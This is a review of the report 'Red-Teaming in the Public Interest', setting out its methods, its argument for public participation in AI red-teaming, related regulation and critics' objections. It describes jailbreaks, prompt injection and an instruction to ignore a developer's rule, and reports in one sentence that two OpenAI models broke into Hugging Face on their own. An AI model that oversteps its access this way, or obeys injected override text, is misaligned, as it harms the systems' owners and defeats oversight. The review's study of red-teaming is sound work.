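# Red-Teaming in the Public Interest: The Case for Opening AI Red-Teaming to the Public

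## What red-teaming is and how the report studied it

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by Ranjit Singh, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, is a research report on how people look for failures in generative AI. Generative AI systems learn from very large datasets to produce new text, images, audio or video, usually in response to a plain-language request. Red-teaming means appointing people to challenge a plan, organisation or technical system to find out how it can fail. Armies and computer security teams were doing it long before AI companies adopted the term.

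Two nonprofits produced the report over about a year and a half. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, studies the social effects of technology. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) helps communities recognise and manage weaknesses in AI systems. Singh, Emnet Tafesse, Briana Vecchione and Jacob Metcalf worked on the report for Data & Society, and Blili-Hamelin, Carol Anderson and Beth Duckles for ARVA. The Omidyar Network, the Brown Institute for Media Innovation and the Siegel Family Endowment partly funded the work. The report came out on 9 February 2025.

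Red-Teaming in the Public Interest examines how to test generative AI in ways that anticipate harm and protect the public interest. It also considers whose interests the testing protects, who gets to decide what counts as bad behaviour in a model, and whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

### Three families of method

Red-teaming is older than computing. Singh and colleagues trace it to the devil's advocates of the Roman Catholic Church, to war games, and to the "tiger teams" that assessed the reliability of aerospace vehicles. They divide red-teaming methods into three groups, following Micah Zenko's 2015 book *Red Team*.

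In alternative analysis, an organisation assigns someone to build the best possible case against the prevailing view. If a headquarters expects an attack from the north, one officer might have to argue that it will come from the south. In a simulation, people act out conditions that have not arisen. Some may play attackers and others defenders, as in the war games that the US government and think tanks have run with the help of game theory since the early 1960s. A pre-mortem is a simulation without an enemy, in which participants assume that the plan has already failed and work backwards to the likely causes. In a vulnerability probe, testers collect evidence of how rare, extreme or hostile conditions make the real system break down, often by acting as an intruder would.

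People often confuse red-teaming with penetration testing, which is a bounded search for exploitable weaknesses in a computer system. A security red team may use the same techniques, but it also examines the organisation's staff and procedures. A penetration test might establish that an outsider can reach a hospital's patient records through an out-of-date server. A red team would also ask why nobody had updated the server and whether anyone would have noticed the intruder. Will Pearce, a security practitioner whom the authors interviewed, described the job as telling organisations that they needed a risk assessment, rather than attacking their models. The authors call this wider view "sociotechnical" because it covers both the technology and the people, organisations and settings around it.

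### How an exercise with generative AI works

Developers have traditionally evaluated machine-learning models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items used to score and compare models. Practitioners gave Singh and colleagues four reasons why benchmarks work poorly for generative AI. The range of possible requests and answers is practically unlimited. The training data is so vast that developers do not fully know what it contains, so they cannot easily predict what a model has learned. A single model serves many purposes, including some its developers did not foresee. Because these models take ordinary language as input, anyone who can use one can also attack it. An AI safety practitioner in industry, whom the authors call Jasmine, said that for lack of good alternatives "red-teaming is our evaluation to some extent".

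Most exercises follow four steps:

1. The organisers gather a group of people who think critically and have different kinds of expertise. They may be employees, outside consultants or members of the public.
2. They give the group access to the system. This can mean anything from the public website to an unmoderated version of the model, or even a look inside the company that built it.
3. They invite the group to find or provoke undesirable behaviour.
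4. They analyse the evidence, so that the developer can correct the faults and test later models for them.

The third step is usually interactive prompting. A tester writes a request, reads the model's answer, and uses it to write the next request. Software can also do this, with one language model generating the requests and another program grading the answers.

Testers tend to call their requests "attacks", and some are, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets around a model's safety restrictions, while a prompt injection disguises a malicious instruction as legitimate input. Gavin, a cybersecurity practitioner, traced the underlying weakness to language models receiving the developer's instructions and the user's words in the same space, so the user's words can pass for instructions.

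A model can also produce harmful output when nobody is attacking it. In the Adversarial Nibbler challenge of July 2023, the organisers asked the public for harmless-looking requests that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. Some innocent descriptions of everyday scenes produced images with racist stereotypes.

Someone has to judge whether each answer is a failure, which requires a norm for how the model should behave as well as an observation of what it did. Singh and colleagues give an example from the Model Spec, a document in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave. A developer tells the model to tutor a school pupil in algebra without giving away solutions, and the pupil tells it to ignore that and solve the problem. A complete and correct solution counts as a failure because OpenAI's rule puts the developer's instructions above the user's.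 Other cases have no written rule. Emily, who works on AI safety in industry, defined a failure as a case where a person would say "this shouldn't have happened". Red-teaming usually produces a dataset of requests, the model's answers and people's verdicts on those answers.

Practitioners disagree about whether prompting alone counts as red-teaming, and the term covers a wide range of activities. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) compared earlier exercises and found that they differed in what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what decisions the results informed. The exercises also differed in purpose, which was often vague.

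### Hackers, flaggers and models that publish

Singh and colleagues use two histories to explain why a company would ask outsiders to look for faults in its product. One starts with the hackers of the 1980s, whom governments and the press portrayed as criminals. During the 1990s, people began to distinguish "white hats", who worked openly with companies and governments, from "black hats", who stayed secretive and distrusted corporate authority. By the end of the decade, "gray hats" were publishing flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq to pressure companies to fix them. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of a hacker collective called L0pht to testify about computer security, a sign that hackers were becoming respectable. Many went on to work as security red-teamers. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders for reports of bugs, though Singh and colleagues point out that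 these bounties also turned hacking into gig work on the companies' terms.

The other history concerns ordinary users. In the mid-2000s web companies began to release software in "perpetual beta", a permanent trial state, and left users to find faults that testing departments would once have caught. Social media companies also relied on users to supply the content, and could not or would not check it all as it appeared, so they gave users a button for flagging posts. Users have to fit their objection into a preset category such as harassment or hate speech, and they rarely learn how the platform reached its decision. Organised groups can also flag posts they merely dislike. Companies added automatic filters and passed much of the remaining work to contract moderators outside the rich countries. By this stage users and hackers were doing a good deal of the fault-finding, while the companies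 still decided how to respond to what they found.

A social media company could treat an abusive post as somebody else's speech, but a generative AI chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product. Sam, who works on responsible AI in industry, said this called for a higher standard because people may take the output as "carrying [the company's] voice". Security teams also had little experience with ordinary customers, who are the most likely to get a bad answer even though they aren't trying to break anything. Paras, another responsible-AI practitioner, said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

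Before ChatGPT was released, companies began red-teaming AI with the methods they already had. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and later widened its work from security flaws to false and offensive output. In February 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used one language model to write test requests for another. That April, OpenAI reported on experts' tests of its image generator DALL·E 2. In August, Anthropic described paying crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers and letting them decide what counted as harmful.

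The general public became involved in red-teaming in 2023, after the White House announced in May that leading developers would put their language models through a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, the largest annual computer security conference. According to Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023), researchers from both organisations attended to understand where red-teaming fitted among the many efforts to measure and manage the risks of AI.

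### What governments ask for

Two months after the conference, on 30 October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave red-teaming an official definition in the United States. It described red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. These flaws included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse. According to Singh and colleagues, the order required companies to red-team their foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath products such as ChatGPT. The companies had to share their results, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write the standards for judging them. President Trump revoked the order, one of the two legal mandates in the report's introduction, on 20 January 2025, 20 days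 before the report appeared.

The US government returned to model testing on narrower terms in June 2026. Under a new executive order, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable ones, before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Companies may decline, and officials have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House settled the testing framework in August, and the tests cover the models' ability to hack, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Tests of that kind don't cover discriminatory answers, which the 2023 order counted as a flaw.

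Outsiders cannot check the details because the White House had still not published the framework in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner could not even determine which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). That same month, the Federation of American Scientists argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely on faith in institutions.

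Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". These are models capable and widespread enough to affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows for internal or independent external testing, so a company can use its own staff.

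The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but the rules for general-purpose models went ahead.

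The change did give ordinary people one thing, a new tool through which any person or company can report a suspected breach to the Commission. Gao (2026) describes it in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The tool lets the public complain about a model but not take part in testing it. The same article reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

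### How the authors gathered their evidence

The research began at DEF CON in August 2023, where the authors watched participants queue for the challenge, listened to experts on stage and talked to people in the hallways. They observed two more public events in early 2024 and surveyed the literature on evaluating generative AI. They also held 26 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a set of topics but lets the conversation move beyond them. They found interviewees by snowball sampling, starting with people they or their organisations knew, who then led them to others. Interviewees received a $25 gift card per half-hour, and most appear under pseudonyms.

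The team analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, in which researchers develop categories from the material instead of testing a preset hypothesis. Each member labelled a share of the transcripts, and the group turned recurring patterns into a shared codebook. A second member then reviewed each transcript.

Singh and colleagues say they did not aim for a statistically representative sample. Their interviews can show what practitioners argue about and the reasons they give, but not how many in the field hold a given view. The list of interviewees also leans towards professionals. Eleven of the 26 have a background in industry, and only six are listed as participants in a public event. Those six include a researcher and artist who also tests models under contract, a media artist, and three community college students. This is a limited sample of the public for a study of the public's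 role, although the observation at events makes up for some of this.

The age of the interviews is another limit. All but one date from 2023, when discussion centered on chatbots and image generators and Executive Order 14110 was either forthcoming or newly issued. What the interviewees said about the difficulty of defining harm is probably less dated than their accounts of company practice. None of them was describing models that break into other companies' systems unprompted.

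The authors disclose that they were not neutral. They share a commitment to preventing harms such as stereotyping and misinformation, and their organisations want governments to give such harms due weight. ARVA, one of their two organisations, was also a community partner in the DEF CON challenge, one of the three events studied. This brought the authors close to the people who designed the exercise, but it also gave ARVA a stake in how the event came across.

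## The report's argument and recommendations

Singh and colleagues want red-teaming to become "ongoing collective sociotechnical inquiry". People inside and outside AI companies would keep investigating how AI systems, and the organisations and settings around them, go wrong. They would be guided by critical thinking rather than by methods fixed in advance. The case rests on four premises, which they develop in different parts of the report.

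### From value judgements to collective inquiry

The first premise is that deciding what counts as a failure takes a value judgement. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. Most observers blamed a hidden step that added words about diversity to users' requests, so that a request for pictures of chief executives would not return only white men. More testing could not have settled the disagreement between people who held that a model should not repeat the biases of the past and those who held that correcting for them was "woke" or ahistorical.

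People also disagree more about some harms than about others. Singh and colleagues call a risk dissentive if people may dispute its definition and seriousness, as with hate speech, and consentive if people agree about it, as with a model leaking private information. The terms come from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which sorted 104 papers and found that 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. The paper concluded that too much effort was going into behaviour that is acceptable in some contexts.

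Singh and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, that disagreement is a reason to have more people judge. As Emily, the AI safety practitioner, told them, "we cannot really define for other people what is safe". The researchers who distinguished the two kinds of risk also describe them as a spectrum. They count material for phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords, as unacceptable in any situation, but a company teaching its staff to spot such messages might well want some examples.

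The third premise is that testers who behave like attackers do not show how a model fails in ordinary use. Sam, an industry practitioner, disliked calling content-safety tests red-teaming because "it does cast our users as the adversary". David, who audits algorithmic systems, described an image generator that draws every nurse as a white woman. A determined tester will find that bias but cannot tell how often users will ask for a nurse. Companies can use red-teaming data to calculate how often a model breaks a safety policy or refuses a harmless request, but Singh and colleagues warn that those rates may not hold for ordinary users. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a study of practitioners and the datasets they build, supports the premise, finding that practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user.

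People who live with a system, or with the problems it handles, know things its builders do not. Roxana Daneshjou, a doctor who also works on machine learning, pointed out that models can do well on medical licensing questions that don't reflect the practice of medicine. A college student who chose the name GNAReddy asked a model about her small home town in India and got only generalities. Singh and colleagues call Daneshjou's kind of knowledge "domain expertise" and GNAReddy's kind "cultural expertise", and they want red-teaming to include both alongside expertise in AI.

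If these premises hold, a single team with a checklist will miss a lot. The authors quote Gregory Fontenot, a former director of the US military's school for red-teamers: "When you hear 'best practices,' run for your lives." They accept that established practices are essential but argue that these practices cannot rule out failure in a complex system. A red team also cannot certify that a model is safe. Paras compared red-teaming to an antigen test for COVID-19, where a positive result probably means you have the disease but a negative one is only weak evidence that you don't.

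### Power, uncertainty and disagreement

Unequal power was one of three problems that kept coming up in the debates Singh and colleagues followed. A few companies build models that other people use across many industries and countries, and a few countries shape the rules for governing those models. Singh and colleagues therefore don't want companies alone to decide what counts as harm.

Another was uncertainty about values as well as technology. Pravin, who works on responsible AI, traced it to "uncertainty with what we desire to begin with". The third was a lack of consensus among experts, who disagree about how much of AI's promise is hype, which risks governments should put first, and whether testing for fairness counts as red-teaming. Singh and colleagues would like practitioners to spend less time on these disputes and more time trying out methods.

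*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* also objects to a common picture of AI as an outside force from which society needs protection. Red-teaming, with its talk of enemies and attacks, fits that picture. The report calls the relationship between AI and society "co-constitutive", meaning that each shapes the other. Developers build models from what people have written and done, and the models then affect how people work and deal with one another. The model's lack of information about GNAReddy's town, for example, probably began with how little people had written about it online.

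On this view, disagreements over what red-teaming is are a normal part of working out what people want from AI. The view still allows for adversaries, since people do steal and attack models, and the report also covers security testing. In practice, it leads testers to look outside the model for the causes of problems.

### Dewey, Lippmann and two kinds of feedback

The report takes its idea of the public from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought of publics as groups that form around a problem affecting them. There are many such groups, their interests conflict, and democracy's task is to bring the conflicts into the open where people can weigh them. Singh and colleagues give the example of AIDS activists in the United States, who were not scientists but influenced research sponsored by the National Institutes of Health.

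A later essay by the same authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University contrasts Dewey with the journalist Walter Lippmann. Lippmann thought modern life was too complicated for ordinary citizens to hold an informed opinion on every question, and preferred government managed by experts. Dewey answered that experts who never hear what the masses need will govern in the interests of a few. He thought citizens needed to be able to judge what the experts' findings meant for their common concerns, though he did not expect them to carry out technical investigations themselves.

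The essay uses this old debate to distinguish two kinds of public feedback. Instrumental feedback helps improve a system by turning people's worries into something engineers can work with, such as a dataset, a score or a rule. Deliberative feedback is part of overseeing the people who build the system. It starts from something like a bad answer and opens a discussion about priorities and who is responsible.

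If a chatbot describes a disability in an insulting way, a developer could record the answer and train the next model to avoid it, which would be an instrumental use of red-teaming. Disabled people might also ask why a public service adopted the chatbot without consulting them, which would be a deliberative use. The authors consider both uses necessary. They class the Adversarial Nibbler challenge as instrumental, a community event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa as deliberative, and the DEF CON challenge as a mixture.

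### What the authors recommend

One of the report's two closing observations about public exercises is that collecting prompts is itself a sign of unequal power. The company has already built the system by the time the public takes part, so people can only comment on its answers. Singh and colleagues compare collecting prompts to the flag button on social media, because both turn a complicated concern into a labelled piece of data. Developers could reply that models are always being developed and that today's prompts help train the next one. The authors grant that such data is useful, but they call supplying it "a very narrow form of public participation".

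The second observation is that public events teach people about living with fallible models, even if they don't uncover the new flaws that security professionals want. Some evidence supports this. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), researchers had people test models for stereotypes about their own groups. Participants described becoming more critical of AI's answers, and most said they would do it again, although the work had clear negative psychological effects. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a test of whether participants later spotted more errors.

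Singh and colleagues make several recommendations throughout the text, though not in a numbered list. They want testers to look beyond the model, borrowing from security red-teaming and from safety engineering, which studies how unsafe practices come to seem normal inside an organisation. They also want the public to help shape systems still in development, and they ask organisers to recruit more widely, build people's expertise, and earn their trust by giving something back.

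*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* argues that companies should act on what testers find by gathering enough evidence to understand a problem, reducing the harm and disclosing what they have learned. It gives the example of David, who tested a model for a developer and never learned whether the developer had changed its filters or content policy. Philip, an AI governance expert, thought OpenAI should not start training GPT-5 until it had dealt with what red-teamers found in GPT-4.

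Researchers wrote in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) that the public knows very little about how testers do red-teaming. But Singh and colleagues warn that compulsory publication could tempt companies to run easier or fewer tests. For dangerous flaws, they favour coordinated disclosure, in which testers tell the system's owner first and allow time for a remedy. In the United States, people who test models in good faith without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued, so Singh and colleagues discuss safe harbors, which are promises or rules that protect these testers. Philip also suggested paying red-teamers from public and charitable funds to avoid the conflict of interest that comes with taking a developer's money.

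### Twelve design choices

The report's first appendix breaks a red-teaming exercise down into 12 choices.

| | Design choice | Options |
|---|---|---|
| What | 1. Target | The system's performance alone, or also the organisation and setting around it |
| | 2. Purpose | Look for failures named in advance, or search openly for unknown ones |
| | 3. Policy domain | Security against attackers, or sociotechnical safety in ordinary use |
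| Who | 4. Leading entity | The system's owner, a civic testing organisation, or individuals |
| | 5. Approval | The owner officially agrees, or does not |
| | 6. Expertise | AI, domain or cultural |
| | 7. Compensation | Non-monetary benefits, prizes, a contract or employment |
| | 8. Public participation | Open to all, or by invitation |
| How | 9. Access | Public access only, or some proprietary information as well |
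| | 10. Scale | Expert teams, paid crowdworkers, public crowdsourcing or automation |
| | 11. Disclosure | Full, selective or none |
| | 12. Participation method | Focus groups, competitions or educational events |

An invented example shows how much the choices matter. A city wants the public to test its chatbot, which answers questions about housing benefit. It might hold a competition, open to everyone, in which contestants spend an afternoon at laptops and win prizes for provoking the most errors. The rules would name the errors in advance, such as a wrong income limit or a leaked address, so that judges could score entries quickly. The city would then have hundreds of logged conversations and would probably decide for itself which to publish.

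A tenants' charity might run a focus group, paying eight people who have claimed the benefit to read some of the chatbot's answers and talk about what happened when they applied. One tenant might notice that the chatbot correctly tells claimants to bring their papers to an office, but that the office closes before she finishes work. The competition's judges would have marked that answer as correct. The group might also ask whether the city should have hired another clerk instead. But eight people could easily miss a leak that 200 contestants would find within an hour, and their discussion would not be a reliable measure of how often the chatbot makes mistakes.

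Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that even the wording of the instructions can change what an exercise finds. They ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, varying the instructions but keeping the attacking model and its method the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples, and less often when they contained explicit definitions of harm. The attackers were language models, so the effect on human volunteers may differ. Still, the researchers' conclusion that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery" also applies to the invented city, whose competition would mostly find the errors named in its rules.

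### A reasonable expectation of safety

Singh and colleagues want people's experiences of real harm to count as evidence for putting the harm right and for catching similar problems earlier in development. They propose a test of "reasonable expectation of safety", adapted from the reasonable expectation of privacy. The person must have actually expected to be safe, for example by using the system in line with its usage policy, and publics committed to living in a democratic society must recognise that expectation as reasonable.

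The report's example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within days. The airline refused because its policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow claims after travel.

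On the first question, Moffatt plainly expected the answer to be sound. He had asked the airline's chatbot about its fares, and he spent money based on its answer. The tribunal accepted that he would not have taken a last-minute flight at full price.

The parties disagreed on the second question. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site and, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called the second argument "a remarkable submission". He held that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

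The Air Canada case is a good example of a chatbot failing in ordinary use, since nobody attacked it. A tester who thought like a grieving traveller and compared the answer with the airline's policy could have caught the error before it cost anyone money. The case is a weaker guide to generative AI because the answer may have been prewritten. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT launched. The decision also carries limited weight because it does not come from a court, as Business Law Today noted.

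The test has a gap because companies write their own usage policies. If an airline told customers in its policy to verify everything its chatbot said, a customer who trusted the chatbot might fail the first question through no real fault of their own. The outcome would then depend mostly on the second question, which a single official answered in Moffatt's case. Singh and colleagues want the public to deliberate on such questions, but they don't say who would convene the discussion or what would happen if people remained divided.

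### Where the argument is weakest

The premises support the value of public knowledge better than they support red-teaming events as the way to gather it. Moffatt's experience came to light through a complaint. The AIDS activists influenced research without any such event, and the Knight Institute essay's own example of deliberation is artists' protests against AI-generated art. Complaint systems and interviews with users might gather much of the same knowledge. Red-teaming can find a fault before it harms someone, but an event held after release loses part of that advantage. The argument therefore supports early focus groups better than it supports large competitions on finished models.

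Volunteers are also not a representative sample of the public. A US pilot exercise in late 2024 accepted any resident aged 18 or over who enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). Open enrolment removes a barrier, but it favours people with spare time and an interest in AI. How much this matters depends on what organisers want to learn. One person from a small Indian town can show that a model has no information about it, but a group of volunteers cannot establish how often a model fails its users or what most people would find acceptable. Dewey never meant his publics to be samples, so the authors can defend self-selected groups as participants in a debate, but not as a measure of public opinion.

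Open experimentation is also in tension with the agreed standards that accountability needs. If every organiser picks a different method, a company can choose the exercise that makes its model look good, and a regulator has no baseline for comparison. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* looked at the same variety of methods and called for more top-down guidance and requirements. Singh and colleagues praise experimentation, yet they also write that the inquiry's success depends on whether it produces agreement on methods.

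The report's appendix suggests a partial solution: standardise the reporting and leave the methods open. A regulator could require organisers to publish all 12 choices and the instructions they gave testers, which Feffer and colleagues also want disclosed. Outsiders could then see whether a clean result came from a narrow search. They would still need an agreed standard for how many failures, and of what kind, should keep a model off the market.

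## Objections from specialists, developers and critics of participation

### Whether prompting by amateurs is red-teaming

In computer security, a red team usually comes in last, after the organisation has assessed its risks, scanned its systems for known weaknesses and commissioned penetration tests. The red team looks for whatever that work missed. Will Pearce told Singh and colleagues that much of what companies call red-teaming for generative AI is "just scanning for normal things that should have been done prior to release". On this view, volunteers who spend an afternoon typing requests into a chatbot are doing quality testing, or at best a penetration test.

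Zhì, an expert on AI governance and risk management, complained of "a lack of respect for expertise in testing". Zhì said that the firms AI companies hire to do this testing often recruit people with no background in AI, and asked why anyone should consider their results valid. Testers who don't know how models are built may not know where to look, so the developer learns very little if they find nothing.

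The definition of red-teaming matters because laws and company promises use the term, and a company could keep a promise to red-team its models by doing the cheapest activity that goes by that name. Gavin, the cybersecurity practitioner, said that people in security get "really salty" when others apply the term to tests of fairness or transparency. Sven Cattell, an organiser of the AI Village at DEF CON, made a similar complaint in a 2024 talk, according to a summary in the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Cattell traced the first documented vulnerability in a machine-learning model to 2004 and said that many new "AI red teamers" did not know this history. Some were protecting brands by stopping chatbots from saying bad things and others were testing for bias, neither of which Cattell counted as red-teaming.

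The bluntest version appeared in the *Hackers' Almanack*, which DEF CON published with the University of Chicago. It came out in early February 2025, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025), within days of Singh and colleagues' report. Its chapter on AI is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", though the argument is milder. Cattell wrote there that public red-teaming of a model "is not possible" because the documents describing what models are supposed to do are fragmented and inadequate. Without such a description, testers cannot show that a model has failed. Cattell would still include outsiders, and proposes that developers state the uses and limits of their models and pay bounties for reports that give statistical evidence of a flaw.

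Singh and colleagues describe the dispute over the name as "boundary-work", the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for how scientists separate their profession from other activities. Gieryn's example was the 19th-century physicist John Tyndall, who distinguished science from religion in some contexts and from practical engineering in others. AI practitioners sometimes insist on a boundary and sometimes experiment with it. Pearce did both, and told the researchers that "the definition is being discovered".

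Singh and colleagues cite as an example of experimentation the people who began sharing jailbreaks online within months of ChatGPT's release. Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski studied them in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) and found that professional red-teamers look for ways a model can fail, whereas jailbreakers often just want it to obey. Singh and colleagues accept that these amateurs do not test security realistically, but think such efforts help to work out what red-teaming of generative AI should be.

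*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* also answers Zhì by counting domain and cultural expertise alongside knowledge of AI. Paras joked that a customer paying a billion dollars for a medical AI system would not use it to produce swear words. The danger was wrong advice, which Paras needed doctors to identify.

Grace, who audits algorithmic systems, explained why AI red-teaming differs from security testing. A company defending itself against hackers needs people who think like hackers, but anyone can use a chatbot, and specialists are "less representative" of the people who do. Testers who know a system well can also become complacent and keep looking for the failures they already know.

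This reply is convincing for failures in ordinary use but much less convincing for security. Whether a result is valid depends on what the tester claims. If a city's chatbot gives a tenant the wrong income limit, the logged conversation proves the error no matter who typed the question. Training matters more for estimating how common the error is, or for finding an attack that takes technical skill.

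Some volunteers would partly agree with Zhì. Whistledown, who attended the Tulsa event, rated the skill in the room at "level zero to level one" and wanted organisers to introduce the material in stages. But beginners can learn quickly. At DEF CON's 2024 exercise, where model makers gave participants feedback, the person who earned the most in bounties had never heard of model evaluations before, according to DEF CON.

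Cattell's complaint about missing descriptions is harder to answer, because Singh and colleagues themselves argue that testers need a norm to judge a failure. The tenant can find that norm in the city's published rules, but testers of a general-purpose model with no stated purpose would first have to agree on one.

### Breadth, depth and cost

Developers have a practical reason to invite outsiders, because no in-house team can anticipate every request users will make. They care mostly about coverage, and each way of achieving it has a drawback. Experts can probe deeply but are expensive to recruit and train. Jasmine, the AI safety practitioner, said her team red-teamed only major releases because testing every small change would cost too much and slow down experiments. Crowds are cheaper and cover more ground, but they tend to probe less deeply. Automated testing is fast and cheap, but someone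 has to judge whether the results are reliable.

In a 2022 study, Anthropic hired crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, and asked them to "make the AI behave badly". Some workers wrote one template for an insulting request and kept swapping words in it. This helped them finish more tasks and earn more, but it did little to uncover new problems. Ryan, a security practitioner, described the general problem as an "emphasis on fast work, not quality work".

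DeepMind used a language model to write the requests and a classifier, a program trained to recognise offensive text, to grade the answers. Singh and colleagues report that DeepMind tested about ten times as many requests as Anthropic did. This helped the researchers trace failures to their causes. They found, for instance, that one offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the model's training data, and recommended removing it before the next training run.

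In 2024, Anthropic wrote that community exercises tend to reveal "general types of harm" rather than specific threats in high-risk areas. The company also thought that these exercises came closest to showing how a model would behave in public use. A developer could reasonably conclude that the public should look for a wide range of harms, experts should investigate specific high-risk threats, and software should run tests in large numbers. On this view, public debate about how the company is run could happen elsewhere, without spending the testing budget.

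Developers have since combined these methods. OpenAI uses internal teams, external experts and automated systems, according to *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), the company's summary of a talk by Lama Ahmad, who leads its red-teaming. In February 2025, Ahmad also spoke about the value of human red-teaming at *Red Teaming Generative AI Harm*, Data & Society's panel on the report. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, gives the public the supporting role of complementing expert testers and widening the range of risks they cover.

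By 2026, researchers could run thousands of attacks without a human attacker, as Feffer, Qian and colleagues did in their study of instructions. But a higher count of failures can be hard to interpret. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), an industry paper, points out that a company may find more harmful outputs because it has expanded its testing, not because its system has become more dangerous.

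Singh and colleagues accept that people and software complement each other, but object that someone still has to decide which harms to cover. A classifier learns what counts as offensive from examples that people have chosen. Language models can also associate negative words with terms such as "Black" or "Muslim", so an automated grader may flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones. Sam, the responsible-AI practitioner, asked, "How do you trust the red team LLM?" and noted that a person eventually has to act on the results.

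Human testers have this problem too. Paras found that people given a list of known harms tend to fall back on it, even when the organisers encourage them to look further. Pravin objected to telling crowdworkers how to judge an answer because "it erases their own values". If a developer recruits a varied crowd but gives everyone the same instructions, it may lose much of that variety.

The argument about who defines harm succeeds, and it will still hold as software improves. The argument that machines lack imagination has become less convincing. Emily doubted in October 2023 that AI models would ever match the coverage of human testers, and Anthropic suggested in 2024 that automated attacks might be less "novel and creative" than human ones, but both were talking about much weaker models than those of late 2026. Singh and colleagues also don't compare what a public event finds with what experts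 and software could find for the same money, which a developer would need to know to choose between them.

### Free labour and borrowed legitimacy

Zuri, a community college student who took part in the 2023 DEF CON challenge, thought the event could change who holds power over AI and bring a wider range of people into its evaluation. But Zuri worried that participants might give away personal information without realising it, and that this information was worth far more to the companies than any feedback. Zuri said the companies looked "really cool" from the outside for listening to communities, but "they're just harvesting data".

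Participants may also be doing unpaid work for companies that have a great deal to gain from it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, by Tarleton Gillespie of Microsoft Research and co-authors, observes that the first company to "tame" its generative AI products could capture the market. Red-teaming also reassures the public, governments and investors. A volunteer who finds a fault may therefore improve both the product and its reputation. The essay calls for research into red-teamers' working conditions and the psychological effects of the work, drawing on what happened to content moderators. Gillespie also discussed the parallel with content moderators at the Data & Society panel.

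*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* itself provides some of the evidence for this criticism. It describes the history of crowdwork in the technology industry as rife with exploitation, with large differences in pay for workers outside rich countries. Pravin called this a "human rights issue". Emma, an academic who tested models under contract, found the work useful for her research but acknowledged that she didn't depend on it for a living. For people who do, the work is temporary and comes without employment benefits. Caroline Sinders, a researcher and artist, said that companies often ask people from civil society, especially those who work on online gender-based violence, to test their systems.

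Confidentiality agreements can also keep problems hidden. Paid testers often sign them, and some told the researchers that they had avoided raising a safety issue with the company that hired them. They feared that discussing it under the agreement would prevent them from speaking or writing about it publicly.

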